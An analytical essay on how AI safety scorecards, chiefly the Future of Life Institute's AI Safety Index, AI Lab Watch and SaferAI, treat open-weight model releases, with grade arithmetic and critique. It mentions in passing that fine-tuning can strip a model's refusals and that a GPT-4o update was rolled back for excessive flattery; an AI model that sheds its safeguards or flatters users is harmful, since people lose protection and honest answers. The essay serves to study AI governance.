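# Should releasing open weights lower an AI developer's safety score?

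## What open-weight release is and how a safety score can count it

An AI safety scorecard is a published set of grades for companies that build AI models. The grades cover things like how a company tests for dangerous abilities, what it discloses and who can stop a launch. Some of these companies also let anyone download their models, after which they cannot control who uses the models or for what. Anyone who writes a scorecard has to decide whether this should lower a company's grade, even if only by leaving it out.

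### Weights, services and "open source"

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that runs them. Training, the expensive part, adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model without its developer. They can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model legal vocabulary, but it can also weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

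Most people reach a closed model through its developer's service, either by typing into a website or by using software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API). The model runs on machines the developer controls, and users receive only its output. In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights on a public site such as Hugging Face for anyone to copy. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes a spectrum from models kept for internal use, through hosted and API access, to releases of weights, data and code together. Zhang places the important boundary where the public can download the weights, because the developer loses operational control there.

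A developer can widen access to a model in stages before publishing its weights. Z.ai, a Chinese company, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then broadened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

Strictly, an "open-source" release includes not only the weights but also the training code and the training data, or a thorough account of that data, so that outsiders can see how the developer made the model. People often use the term for any downloadable model, but most releases of leading models include only the weights. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, a director of the institute (Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI), says of releasing weights alone, "That's not an open model. That's open distribution." The weights are enough to run and alter the model, so they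 are what matters for misuse. A license can forbid harmful uses, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel doubt in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that developers can enforce such terms. They cite allegations that Meta's models served Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition.

### What the developer keeps and what it gives up

| Safeguard | Through the developer's service | After the weights are public |
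|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Work, and the developer can strengthen them | Come with the weights, but anyone can fine-tune them away |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs and updates them | The developer can supply a filter, but users choose whether to run it |
| Monitoring for misuse | The developer can watch traffic on its own service | The developer cannot see copies running elsewhere |
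| Identity checks | The developer can require them | None on an unrestricted download |
| Account bans | The developer can shut a user out | No account is needed, so there is none to close |
| Fixes and withdrawal | The developer can replace the model or switch it off | The developer can offer a new version, but old copies keep working |

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) state the loss more bluntly than the table does, writing that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. They wrote the framework for the safety organization Concordia AI and for Z.ai, which releases open weights itself, so the claim goes against Z.ai's interest. Their own evidence shows that the claim is slightly too strong. They report that models whose developers filtered hazardous material out of the training data resist harmful fine-tuning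 much better than models patched afterwards, and that protection also remains after release.

OpenAI accepted the same loss when it published two open-weight models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that OpenAI could then neither add mitigations nor revoke access. Businesses that want the protections OpenAI provides on its own service may have to build them themselves. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that a developer can publish a patch but cannot make users install it.

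Developers of closed models do use these controls. OpenAI reported in its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that it had rolled back a GPT-4o update after finding the new version overly flattering. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that was using its Claude Code tool, banned the accounts and notified affected organizations. In 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. Anthropic could do so because the models ran on a service it controlled, but it could not have taken downloaded copies offline.

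These controls also fail. According to the Future of Life Institute's record of incidents, OpenAI banned the account of the person later suspected of the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but the suspect opened a second account that escaped detection. Tse and colleagues add that customers have overridden a closed model's refusals through the fine-tuning service its developer sells. The loss described in the table's right-hand column is real, but the left-hand column lists controls a developer can use, and whoever scores the developer still has to check whether it uses them well.

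Not everyone who can download a large model can afford to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Beyond Release* that running DeepSeek v3, an open-weight Chinese model, takes eight specialized processors costing at least $256,000, not including servers. Many users will therefore go through a hosting company, which can filter and monitor their use if it chooses to. This protection is limited, because smaller models derived from the same family run on a personal computer. Tse and colleagues also note that one well-equipped team can remove a model's refusals and post the altered copy for everyone else.

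### How a scorecard turns evidence into a grade

The AI Safety Index is a convenient example because its publisher, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, prints the evidence along with the grades. The nonprofit's staff collected company documents, benchmark results, press reports and survey answers on nine companies. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws, and grouped the indicators into six domains. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew about. The nonprofit averaged the experts' grades to get each company's domain grades, then averaged those to get its overall grade, using the American scale on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

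The institute let each expert decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, so it is hard to say how much failing one indicator lowers a company's score. Suppose a company drops from an A to an F on one indicator in a domain that has nine. If the experts weight all nine equally, the domain score falls by 4.0 ÷ 9, or 0.44, and the overall score falls by a sixth of that, about 0.07. If they disregard the indicator, neither score changes. If, improbably, they consider only that indicator, the overall score falls by 0.67. Even a drop of 0.07 can matter, since two companies in the Summer 2026 edition finished 0.01 apart. With fixed weights, a developer could at least calculate how much a release lowered its score.

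### Three routes to a lower score

A safety score can count a release most directly with an indicator about the release itself. The Index's Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning indicator comes close. It distinguishes between fine-tuning on the developer's own platform, where filters stay on, and publishing the full weights, which lets users disable every protection "unless tamper-resistant controls are in place". In principle, a developer could therefore publish weights and still score well on this indicator if its safeguards were hard enough to remove.

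A rubric can also lower an open-weight developer's score without mentioning openness, by giving marks for things that only a closed service can do. One question in the Index's survey is whether a company can roll a deployed model back to an earlier version, globally, within 12 hours. No developer can do that to copies on other people's machines. Z.ai answered yes, which can only be true of the copies it hosts. Such wording can therefore penalize an open-weight developer for answering literally but not one that answers only for its own hosted service. Tse and colleagues found that an earlier framework for advanced models, which Concordia AI had helped to write, relied on identity checks, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment for its middle tier of risk. Anyone who turned that list into indicators would mark down every open-weight developer, perhaps without noticing.

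The least visible way a safety score can count open-weight release is through indicators of something else, such as safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A tester who queries a closed model through its service may be measuring the model together with any filters around it, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that an interface can hide such layers and skew how people see the model. Weights tested on their own have no such filters. It is hard to tell from the published scores how much this matters. On HELM Safety, a Stanford suite scored from 0 to 1, the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 0.96 and 0.97, while those of DeepSeek and Mistral, which publish their weights, averaged 0.80 and 0.67. But on AIR-Bench, another Stanford benchmark, a model from Z.ai had the highest average (0.94). Developers that publish weights can evidently still do well on benchmarks,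 and the low scores may reflect little more than how much work went into refusals.

Such effects can also help an open-weight developer. Under User Privacy, the Index considers whether people can run a company's best model on their own machines, which is easiest when the weights are public.

Because the three routes are independent, one release can lower a developer's score three times. An author who adds an explicit penalty should therefore first check what the rest of the rubric already deducts for release. An author who wants no penalty should check too, because deleting the indicator about release still leaves two other routes through which a release can lower the score.

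### Four rules, and what each takes a score to be

Let S be a developer's score before considering how it distributes its models, p the deduction for a release, and b a bonus for openness. The four rules treat a published model as follows.

| Rule | Model below the danger threshold | Model above it |
|---|---|---|
| Flat penalty | S − p | S − p |
| Threshold penalty | S | S − p |
| No penalty | S | S |
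| Threshold penalty with credit for openness | S + b | S − p, or S − p + b if the credit still counts |

The threshold can be based on the model's capabilities or on marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. A flat penalty needs no threshold, but whoever sets it must still specify which models count. According to the Index's evidence, eight of the nine companies it covers, all except Anthropic, have published the weights of at least one model, but only three (DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral) have published the weights of their flagship. A deduction for releasing any model's weights would therefore apply to nearly every company and hardly change the ranking.

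Which rule seems fair depends on what the score is supposed to measure, and scorecards tend to be vague about this. The Future of Life Institute describes its Index as an assessment of how responsibly companies develop and deploy AI, which suggests that it measures their conduct. Yet one of its six domains covers demonstrated outcomes rather than processes, which is closer to measuring the risk of their products. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, an article in the trade publication eWeek, treats the result as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves and cautions against using it to rank products.

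How carefully a developer tests a model, whether it makes a good decision about releasing it, and how much risk the release creates can easily differ. Suppose two companies publish the same weak model, one after months of trying to make it do harm and the other after no testing at all. The public faces the same risk from both, but only the first company behaved well. A third company that tests just as carefully, finds that its model is dangerous, and publishes it anyway has done exemplary testing but made a terrible decision.

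A flat penalty for releasing open weights makes sense if the score measures conduct and if giving up control of a model is bad conduct whatever the model can do. The penalty is hard to defend as a measure of risk, because releasing a model too weak to help anyone do harm lowers the developer's score as much as releasing a dangerous one.

The no-penalty rule can also rest on a narrower view of conduct, which counts testing, disclosure and internal governance but not the method of distribution. Mistral, the French developer that came last in the Index, takes roughly this view. It complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the Index penalizes open-source efforts, and argued that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls their own setting requires. Businesses that want controls can do this, but the worry remains about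 users who download a model because they want none.

A threshold penalty makes the score at least partly a measure of product risk. Özcan and colleagues defend the corresponding policy for release decisions, under which a developer releases a model's weights only if there is credible evidence that it can mitigate the risks. Tse and colleagues would set a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones, because a closed service reduces some of the danger. They concede that this assumes the closed developer governs itself effectively. Anyone who adopts the penalty because of risk should therefore be ready to mark down dangerous closed models with poor safeguards too. Otherwise, the score will measure risk only for companies that release open weights.

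A score that gives credit for openness comes closer to measuring how good the developer's decision was, because it counts the release's benefits as well as its risks. A scorecard could also award marks for the steps a developer takes before releasing weights. Before releasing its larger open model, OpenAI fine-tuned a copy for biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and its internal safety group concluded that the copy stayed below the company's "High" level of capability. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends starting with a closed or restricted release and releasing the weights only once the developer has enough confidence in its risk management. Marks for such steps would rely mostly on the companies' own accounts, which the Future of Life Institute admits it cannot independently verify.

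Giving credit for open weights also requires deciding which of their benefits belong in a safety score. Tse and colleagues sort the benefits into outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power. Scrutiny and research can make AI safer fairly directly. Cheaper products for small firms are also a benefit, but a scorecard that gave marks for them would be measuring something other than safety.

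## How the AI Safety Index treats open weights

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, an open-weight release counts against a company mainly under Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning, one of nine indicators in the Current Harms domain, but counts in its favor under User Privacy. Reviewers grade whole domains rather than single indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore have to infer how a release affects a company's grade, using the evidence the reviewers saw, the average grades and the comments the institute published.

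### The fine-tuning indicator

The Future of Life Institute says it includes this indicator because published weights may let malicious users strip safety mechanisms that fine-tuning on the developer's own platform would preserve. Its staff compiled the following evidence for the Summer 2026 edition.

| Company | Flagship | Flagship weights | Other models with published weights | Fine-tuning on a hosted service |
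|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | None listed | Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Closed | gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard | GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | Gemma | Several Gemini models |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Closed | Llama | None listed |
| xAI | Grok 4.2 | Closed | Grok 1 | None listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Closed | Other Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models | None listed |
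| DeepSeek | V4 | Published | None listed | None listed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Published | None listed | None listed |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Published | None listed | None listed |

The institute adds that the three flagship models with published weights have no tamper-resistant safeguards, which are protections designed to survive fine-tuning. It says the same of the open models from Meta, xAI and Alibaba, but not of OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for Winter 2025, included the remark for those two as well. A reviewer who saw only the 2026 sheet could wrongly infer that OpenAI's and Google's open models had become harder to tamper with.

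This table classifies companies by whether each published its own best model, regardless of how capable that model is. Mistral Large 3 counts as a frontier release because it is Mistral's flagship, while gpt-oss counts as non-frontier because OpenAI keeps a better model closed. A "frontier" model in this sense can be some way behind the most capable models. The institute chose most of the companies for the capability of their models, but it also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, and it kept DeepSeek even though DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time.

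Suppose company A's best model scores 60 on a test of dangerous skills and company B's scores 100. A publishes its best model, while B keeps its best model closed but publishes another that scores 70. Under this approach, A gets the worse entry even though B published the more dangerous model. A rubric that rated every published model on one scale of capability would avoid this.

If a company discloses nothing about fine-tuning or weights, the institute assumes that the public has access to neither, so the lack of disclosure does not lower the company's score. That is a reasonable default, since outsiders would notice a release. The opposite happens in Risk Assessment, where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported no tests for biological or chemical risks and all got an F.

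The stated reason also assumes that hosted fine-tuning is fairly safe, which may not be true. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) argues that no existing mitigation could guarantee against harmful customization, either of open models or of closed models with a fine-tuning service. It adds that such services can close the gap in risk between open and closed models, so policymakers should pay more attention to how people use models than to whether the models are open. The brief dates from January 2024, and a company that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the training data and ban the customer, so some gap probably remains. But if the brief is even partly right, the indicator should cover hosted services as thoroughly as downloadable weights. The institute notes that Anthropic's and Google's services have safety mitigations but mentions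 none for OpenAI's, which OpenAI is winding down.

### Credit for the same weights

The User Privacy indicator covers whether customers can host a company's flagship model themselves and whether the company trains on users' conversations by default. According to the Future of Life Institute, all nine companies do train on them by default, though several exempt business customers. Private hosting is therefore the clearest difference between companies on this indicator, and only those that publish their flagship's weights can offer it in full.

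But the row on private hosting contains a mistake. Its eight entries for nine companies match, in order, those in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition, which did not cover Mistral. Read from left to right, they give Meta a "Yes" and leave Mistral's cell empty. The "Yes" was correct in 2025, when Meta's flagship was Llama 4 Maverick, but wrong by 2026, when it was Muse Spark. Two pages earlier, the institute describes Muse Spark's weights as protected.

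The institute most likely copied this row from the previous edition and forgot to update it. A shifted column would not explain the error. The last of the eight entries is a "No", with a note that the company has published less powerful models. If that entry belongs to Mistral, it is wrong, because Mistral published its flagship. If it belongs to Alibaba, the seven entries before it line up with the seven companies before Alibaba, and Meta still gets its mistaken "Yes".

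A reviewer who relied on the row would have credited Meta for weights it does not publish and overlooked the weights that Mistral publishes. The fine-tuning entry, which counts against Mistral, was correct. Nobody outside the panel can tell whether the errors affected a grade. If private hosting makes up half of the indicator and reviewers weighted all nine indicators equally, Mistral could have lost at most 4.0 ÷ 9 ÷ 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.04 points, from its overall score.

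Published weights might also earn credit under Supporting External Safety Research, an indicator in the Existential Safety domain. The Future of Life Institute defines this support as mentorships, funding, collaboration and "model access", but doesn't specify whether a public download counts as access. Any credit reviewers gave for published weights did not raise Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral above an F in that domain.

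### How the treatment changed after 2024

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), was more explicit about both the harm and the benefit. Its indicator had the shorter name "Fine-tuning protections" and covered any restriction on fine-tuning that kept safety measures intact. Meta, then the best-known publisher of weights, came last of six companies. Reviewers criticized its release policy under Current Harms because malicious users could easily remove the safeguards. The policy also counted against the company under Governance & Accountability, where the institute reported that Meta's releases had enabled misuse and so undermined accountability.

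The same policy also worked in Meta's favor in two places. In the Risk Assessment entry on outside researchers' access, the institute noted that they could use Meta's weights. Under Existential Safety, reviewers thought that Meta's open approach might reduce the risk of a few actors gaining too much power, though this can't have helped much, since Meta scored 0.17 out of 4.0 in that domain. In its 2024 sheet, the institute also held Meta to a stricter standard of testing. Meta had tested whether its model helped people plan chemical and biological attacks, but the institute noted that Meta's descriptions did not mention removing the safeguards first, which it considered critical for a model with open weights.

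The second edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2025) gave the indicator its present name and its bluntest justification, that companies releasing full weights enable malicious actors to strip all safety protections. The panel criticized Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) for "further amplifying risks" by doing so. Reviewers also acknowledged that the same three companies let users host the models themselves, which allows the highest level of privacy. The institute advised Meta to invest in tamper-resistant safeguards, which would have let it keep releasing weights.

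By Winter 2025 the Future of Life Institute had softened the wording. It said that published weights "may allow" people to remove safeguards, and that users can "potentially" disable all protections unless the developer has made them tamper-resistant. The institute also moved the indicator from a group called Robustness to one called Digital Responsibility. However, it gave Meta firmer advice, urging the company to be more cautious about releasing weights at all. The 2026 edition keeps the softer wording.

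The institute's published findings on Current Harms don't mention weights in either of the last two editions. Reviewers may still care about them, since four of the seven in 2026 had also sat on the 2024 panel and the findings include only some of what reviewers wrote. But a developer would struggle to tell from the 2026 edition whether releasing its flagship model's weights had lowered its score.

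### What the indicator can cost

With equal weighting, an A instead of an F on fine-tuning would raise Mistral's overall score by about 0.07, from 0.33 to about 0.40. Mistral would still have an F overall and rank last, behind DeepSeek at 0.47. Adding the same 0.07 for all three companies that published the weights of their flagship models would put Z.ai at 0.95, DeepSeek at 0.54 and Mistral at 0.40, and the ranking would not change.

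The reviewers may have weighted the indicator more heavily. Mistral was 0.37 short of the 0.7 needed for a D-, which is equivalent to 2.2 points in a single domain. An A for fine-tuning could have closed that gap only if reviewers had given the indicator more than half of the weight in Current Harms. Z.ai's grade makes this very unlikely. Z.ai had the same entry as Mistral and got a C- in the domain, which starts at 1.7. If an F for fine-tuning had made up more than half of that grade, Z.ai would have needed nearly straight As on the other eight indicators to reach a C-.

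The penalty also depends on how many other indicators there are. Current Harms had eight indicators in Summer 2025, seven in Winter 2025 and nine in Summer 2026. With equal weighting, moving from an F to an A on fine-tuning would therefore have raised the overall score by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.07 respectively. The latest drop occurred because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, which are unrelated to model weights. Keeping the penalty for a release constant would require fixing the indicator's weight as well as its wording.

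### Mistral's objection

Mistral complained about the Index to two news organizations after coming last. It argued that its business customers can add their own safety controls. It also told Axios that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is a risk too, and that open models are the check on it. The company told the news agency AFP that the Index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, in a story eNCA ran as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

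The three companies that published the weights of their flagship models ranked fifth, eighth and ninth out of nine, while the top four all keep theirs closed. This seems to support Mistral, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also do far more testing and disclosure than the rest, so they are a poor comparison. The table therefore compares the other six companies, pairing those that received the same grade for Current Harms, the domain that contains the fine-tuning indicator.

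| Company | Flagship weights | Current Harms | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Governance & Accountability | Information Sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Published | C- | F | D- | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Closed | C- | F | D- | D- | D | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | Published | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Meta | Closed | D- | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Mistral | Published | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |
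| xAI | Closed | F | D- | D | F | D | 0.65 |

All six also got an F for Existential Safety. In Current Harms, the three companies that published the weights of their flagship models received a C-, a D- and an F, as did the three that didn't. Meta finished far ahead of DeepSeek, and xAI ahead of Mistral, because of their grades in other domains.

This doesn't rule out a deduction for releasing weights. Two of the closed companies lost marks for harm that had already happened. Reviewers criticized xAI because its Grok chatbot mass-produced sexualized images, including images of children, and Meta for its record on child safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding. Without those incidents, the closed companies might well have scored higher than the open ones. Still, a large deduction for releasing weights would be hard to reconcile with Z.ai's C-.

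Z.ai's grade for Current Harms rose from a D in Winter 2025 to a C- in Summer 2026, although it had released its flagship's weights both times. Its score on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests it should refuse, rose from 0.55 to 0.94 over the same period, though the scores are for different models and the earlier model was not Z.ai's flagship. The higher AIR-Bench score may not explain the higher grade, since DeepSeek's score also rose, from 0.48 to 0.78, while its grade fell from a D+ to a D-.

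Mistral's benchmark results were poor enough to explain much of its F. Its flagship model scored 0.40 on AIR-Bench, while no other tested model scored below 0.77. It also came last on TrustLLM, a test of general trustworthiness, and on a set of safety tests from the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. The institute reports that reviewers thought benchmarks separated the companies most clearly in this domain.

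Mistral's poor result on HELM Safety deserves less trust than its poor result on AIR-Bench. Its HELM Safety average of 0.67, the lowest of any company, is due in large part to a score of 0.14 on BBQ, a social bias test that accepts only exactly matching answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.00 on BBQ after its predecessor scored 0.96, a drop that looks more like a formatting problem than a real increase in bias. Gemini's published average of 0.87 matches its average without BBQ. Leaving BBQ out for Mistral too would raise its average to 0.81, about the same as the published averages for DeepSeek and Z.ai.

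A developer can publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse, as Z.ai's 0.94 on the refusal test shows. Mistral could reply, with some justification, that its models refuse little because it leaves the controls to its customers, so the test penalizes its whole approach. But customers who want a more permissive model could still fine-tune one that was trained to refuse.

The rest of Mistral's low score has little to do with how it distributes its models. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework, no reported tests of Mistral Large 3 for dangerous capabilities and no whistleblower policy. It also judged Mistral the most dismissive of the nine companies about the risks of advanced AI. A framework good enough for the C- that Meta received would have raised Mistral's Safety Frameworks score by more than 1.0 and its overall score by about 0.17 or more. That overall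 gain is over twice what the fine-tuning indicator is worth with equal weighting.

Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey either, although Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that it had reached out "many, many times". Participation is one of ten indicators under Information Sharing. If indicators and domains count equally, moving from an F to an A on it would add 4.0 ÷ 10 ÷ 6, or about 0.07, to the overall score. Answering the 35 questions could have raised Mistral's score about as much as withholding its flagship's weights. The answers might also have raised its score elsewhere in the index, since the survey includes questions about whistleblowing and outside testing.

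The web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort". The suggestions for Mistral are to publish a safety framework and governance structure, engage with existential safety, and do better on benchmarks, and they do not include keeping its weights private.

Mistral is therefore right that the Index counts a release against a developer, but wrong if it thinks this is why it came last. Its argument about concentrated power is stronger. The institute lists concentration of power among the harms that its Current Harms domain does not cover, and the 2024 panel gave Meta some credit for reducing that concentration through openness. The 2026 findings contain no such credit for Mistral.

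### Meta's rise after closing its flagship

In the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, Meta's flagship was the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick, and the company ranked sixth of eight. By Summer 2026 it had switched to the closed Muse Spark, and it ranked fourth of nine. A developer might conclude that closing its best model would raise its rank by two places.

Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, but it would have taken fourth place even without improving. The two companies that had been just ahead of it both fell below 1.10, xAI from 1.17 to 0.65 and Z.ai from 1.12 to 0.88.

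The rise in Meta's score has other explanations. Between the two editions, its grade rose from a D to a D+ for both Risk Assessment and Governance & Accountability, from a D+ to a C- for Safety Frameworks, and from a D- to a D+ for Information Sharing. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with more internal and external testing, a more detailed safety framework, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws related to catastrophic risks. Meta also answered the survey, which it had not done for the previous edition. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined.

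Closing the model may have indirectly helped Meta's Risk Assessment score, even though Risk Assessment has no indicator about weights. Meta reported that Muse Spark without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and that safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta could hardly have relied on the same safeguards if anyone could download the model and fine-tune them away. Reviewers who gave Meta credit for that assessment were therefore partly giving it credit for keeping the model closed.

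Meta's grade for Current Harms, the domain where a direct reward for closing its weights should appear, fell from a D+ to a D-. The new indicator on safety incidents added Meta's child safety record to the assessment, and Muse Spark had no results on any of the four benchmarks, whereas Llama 4 Maverick had scored 0.91 on HELM Safety. Even if reviewers raised Meta from an F to an A on fine-tuning, that would account for only about 0.07 of its 0.22 overall gain with equal weighting.

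## How AI Lab Watch and SaferAI handled the same problem

AI Lab Watch and SaferAI also had to decide how to treat open weights, though neither has an indicator like the one in the AI Safety Index. Zach Stein-Perlman launched the AI Lab Watch scorecard in 2024 and ran it alone, without funding. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Both scorecards give marks for safeguards, and many safeguards work only while a developer hosts its own model.

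### The 2024 dispute over AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch listed actions that would make AI safer and scored each lab on whether it took them. To meet the first of the deployment criteria, a lab could keep its most powerful models private, offer them only through an API or something similar, or name a specific risk-assessment result that would make it stop releasing weights. Other criteria gave marks for safeguards, including enforcement and identity checks on customers ("know your customer", or KYC).

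Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected to the "deployment" category in the online discussion of the launch, where he posted as Dan H. He had expected the category to cover something about output filters, but it seemed to penalize open sourcing, which he said was "not clearly bad right now". If it was mainly a penalty for open sourcing, he wrote, its label should make that clearer. He also disputed the site's statement that Meta released all of its weights. He said Meta was holding back many image and video models because of deepfakes, and that Mark Zuckerberg had said the company would see what problems came up, and which it could mitigate, before deciding whether to open-source a model.

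Zuckerberg's statement is evidence that Meta weighed benefits and drawbacks, but it would not have met the criterion because it didn't specify any result that would stop a release. Meta could have published every future model without contradicting it.

Another commenter, who had given Stein-Perlman feedback on the project, at first thought Hendrycks was wrong, because the first criterion let a lab publish weights if its policy on risk was good enough. After reading the other criteria, the commenter agreed with Hendrycks and called the problem a bug. A lab cannot consistently check users' identities or enforce rules once anyone can download the weights, so it would lose those marks however good its policy was. The commenter also thought these safeguards were not worthwhile for the models of the time, because those models posed little risk. The commenter thought releasing a model such as Meta's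 Llama 3 70B would be good if it was part of a good overall policy, set no bad precedent and revealed no secrets about the model's architecture.

A closed developer with a weak model would also lose marks for skipping identity checks it did not yet need. Exempting open-weight developers from the criteria they cannot meet would therefore have been a poor fix, because they would have scored better than a closed developer with an equally weak model that also skipped the checks.

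### Giving marks for readiness

Stein-Perlman accepted that the criteria were flawed. He also noticed that parts of his site said the criteria required keeping weights private, which he now thought they should not do. He had not put much effort into clarifying this because he didn't think it would change any lab's score.

He proposed a different test for identity checks. A lab would earn the marks by using the checks, or by being prepared to use them once its models reached a stated level of capability or risk, as long as that level was not too high. The table applies the old and new tests to invented developers.

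| Developer | Marks if it must use the checks now | Marks if it must use them or be ready to |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, weak model, checks identities | Yes | Yes |
| Closed, weak model, no checks yet, but a tested system and a reasonable threshold | No | Yes |
| Open weights, weak model, with the same system and threshold | No | Yes |
| Open weights, weak model, no plan | No | No |
| Open weights, model above the developer's own threshold | No | No |

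The last row is an inference. Stein-Perlman did not discuss a lab that ignores its own threshold, but it would be odd to call such a lab prepared. With that row included, his proposal amounts to a threshold penalty in which each developer chooses its threshold and the scorer decides whether it is low enough.

Stein-Perlman acknowledged some problems with it. A lab might be able to use a safeguard but have trouble demonstrating that it can. A lab might also have good reason not to have prepared yet, especially if it is well behind the frontier, and he thought his deployment criteria mostly worked badly for such labs anyway. He also suggested that a lab might deserve full marks for a risky release if it published the model to show people what AI can do and believed that this benefit outweighed the danger. But he noted that capturing every such nuance can make a scorecard harder to read.

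### Why a promise is weak evidence

Under Stein-Perlman's wording, a lab could "say/demonstrate" that it was prepared. The next reply in the exchange objected that these are very different, since any lab can say it. Its writer also ruled out the same leniency for security. A lab should have to show that its weights are secure, because the writer could think of no fully convincing way to show that a lab could secure them if it tried. Setting up a server that withstood well-resourced professional testers would be fairly good evidence, but only for part of what securing weights requires.

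There is a good reason to be stricter about security than about identity checks. A developer with a hosted service can test identity checks on ordinary customers, then make them compulsory before it launches a dangerous model. But it may discover that its security is poor only after the weights are stolen, when it can't get them back.

A developer also cannot get back weights that it published itself. If this year's model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer's tests suggested, being ready to check identities for next year's model does nothing about that danger. Readiness is therefore most convincing when the published model is well below the threshold.

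A developer can also earn marks for a threshold and then drop it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind SaferAI's ratings, describes how xAI put specific capability thresholds into a draft framework. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. In August it published the final framework without those thresholds. A scorer who gives marks for readiness should therefore keep dated copies of each developer's promises and check new models against the old text as well as the current one.

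### The 2025 redesign

Stein-Perlman announced the new AI Lab Watch (2025) scorecard on May 26, 2025. Misuse prevention, one of its seven categories, makes up 12% of the overall score and covers only models that companies offer through an API. It scores companies on their preparations against catastrophic misuse "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm".

This wording resolves both complaints from 2024, whether or not they prompted it. A company with weak models only has to prepare, and no company has to check the identity of people who download its weights. But the wording doesn't cover the release that matters most, which is publishing the weights of a model that can enable catastrophic harm. That isn't deployment through an API, so a scorer could either ignore the release or give the company zero. An author who borrows this wording should add a sentence about such releases.

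In July 2025, Anthropic had 12% for misuse prevention, OpenAI 5% and Google DeepMind 4%, while Meta, DeepSeek, xAI and Microsoft all had 0%. Meta and DeepSeek published the weights of their flagship models, but xAI kept Grok 4 closed and scored no better. Even if Meta's zero was entirely due to its open weights, it had little effect on Meta's overall score of 5%. Matching Anthropic's 12% would have added 0.12 × 12, or about 1.4 points. Matching Anthropic on risk assessment, where Meta had 1% and Anthropic 44%, would have added about 11.6 points.

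Open weights may also have earned Meta and DeepSeek a few points. The category on boosting safety research, worth 14% of the total, covers publishing such research, mentoring outside researchers and giving them deep access to models. Meta scored 28% and DeepSeek 8%, which made up most of each company's overall score. It is unclear how much of this was for their weights, but DeepSeek got only 8% for the whole category even though anyone could download its best model. If Stein-Perlman treated companies alike, downloadable weights were worth at most 0.14 × 8, or 1.1 points overall. That is close to the 1.4 points Meta might have lost under misuse prevention.

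Stein-Perlman wrote that he endorsed the scorecard's words more than its numbers, which were largely judgment calls. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so he never applied the new wording to the more capable open-weight models of 2026.

### What SaferAI counts

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, with a written explanation for each score. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere. SaferAI counts only what a company's framework says, not its model cards, research papers or actual releases. Publishing a model's weights therefore cannot lower a company's score, although what the company writes about its release policy might.

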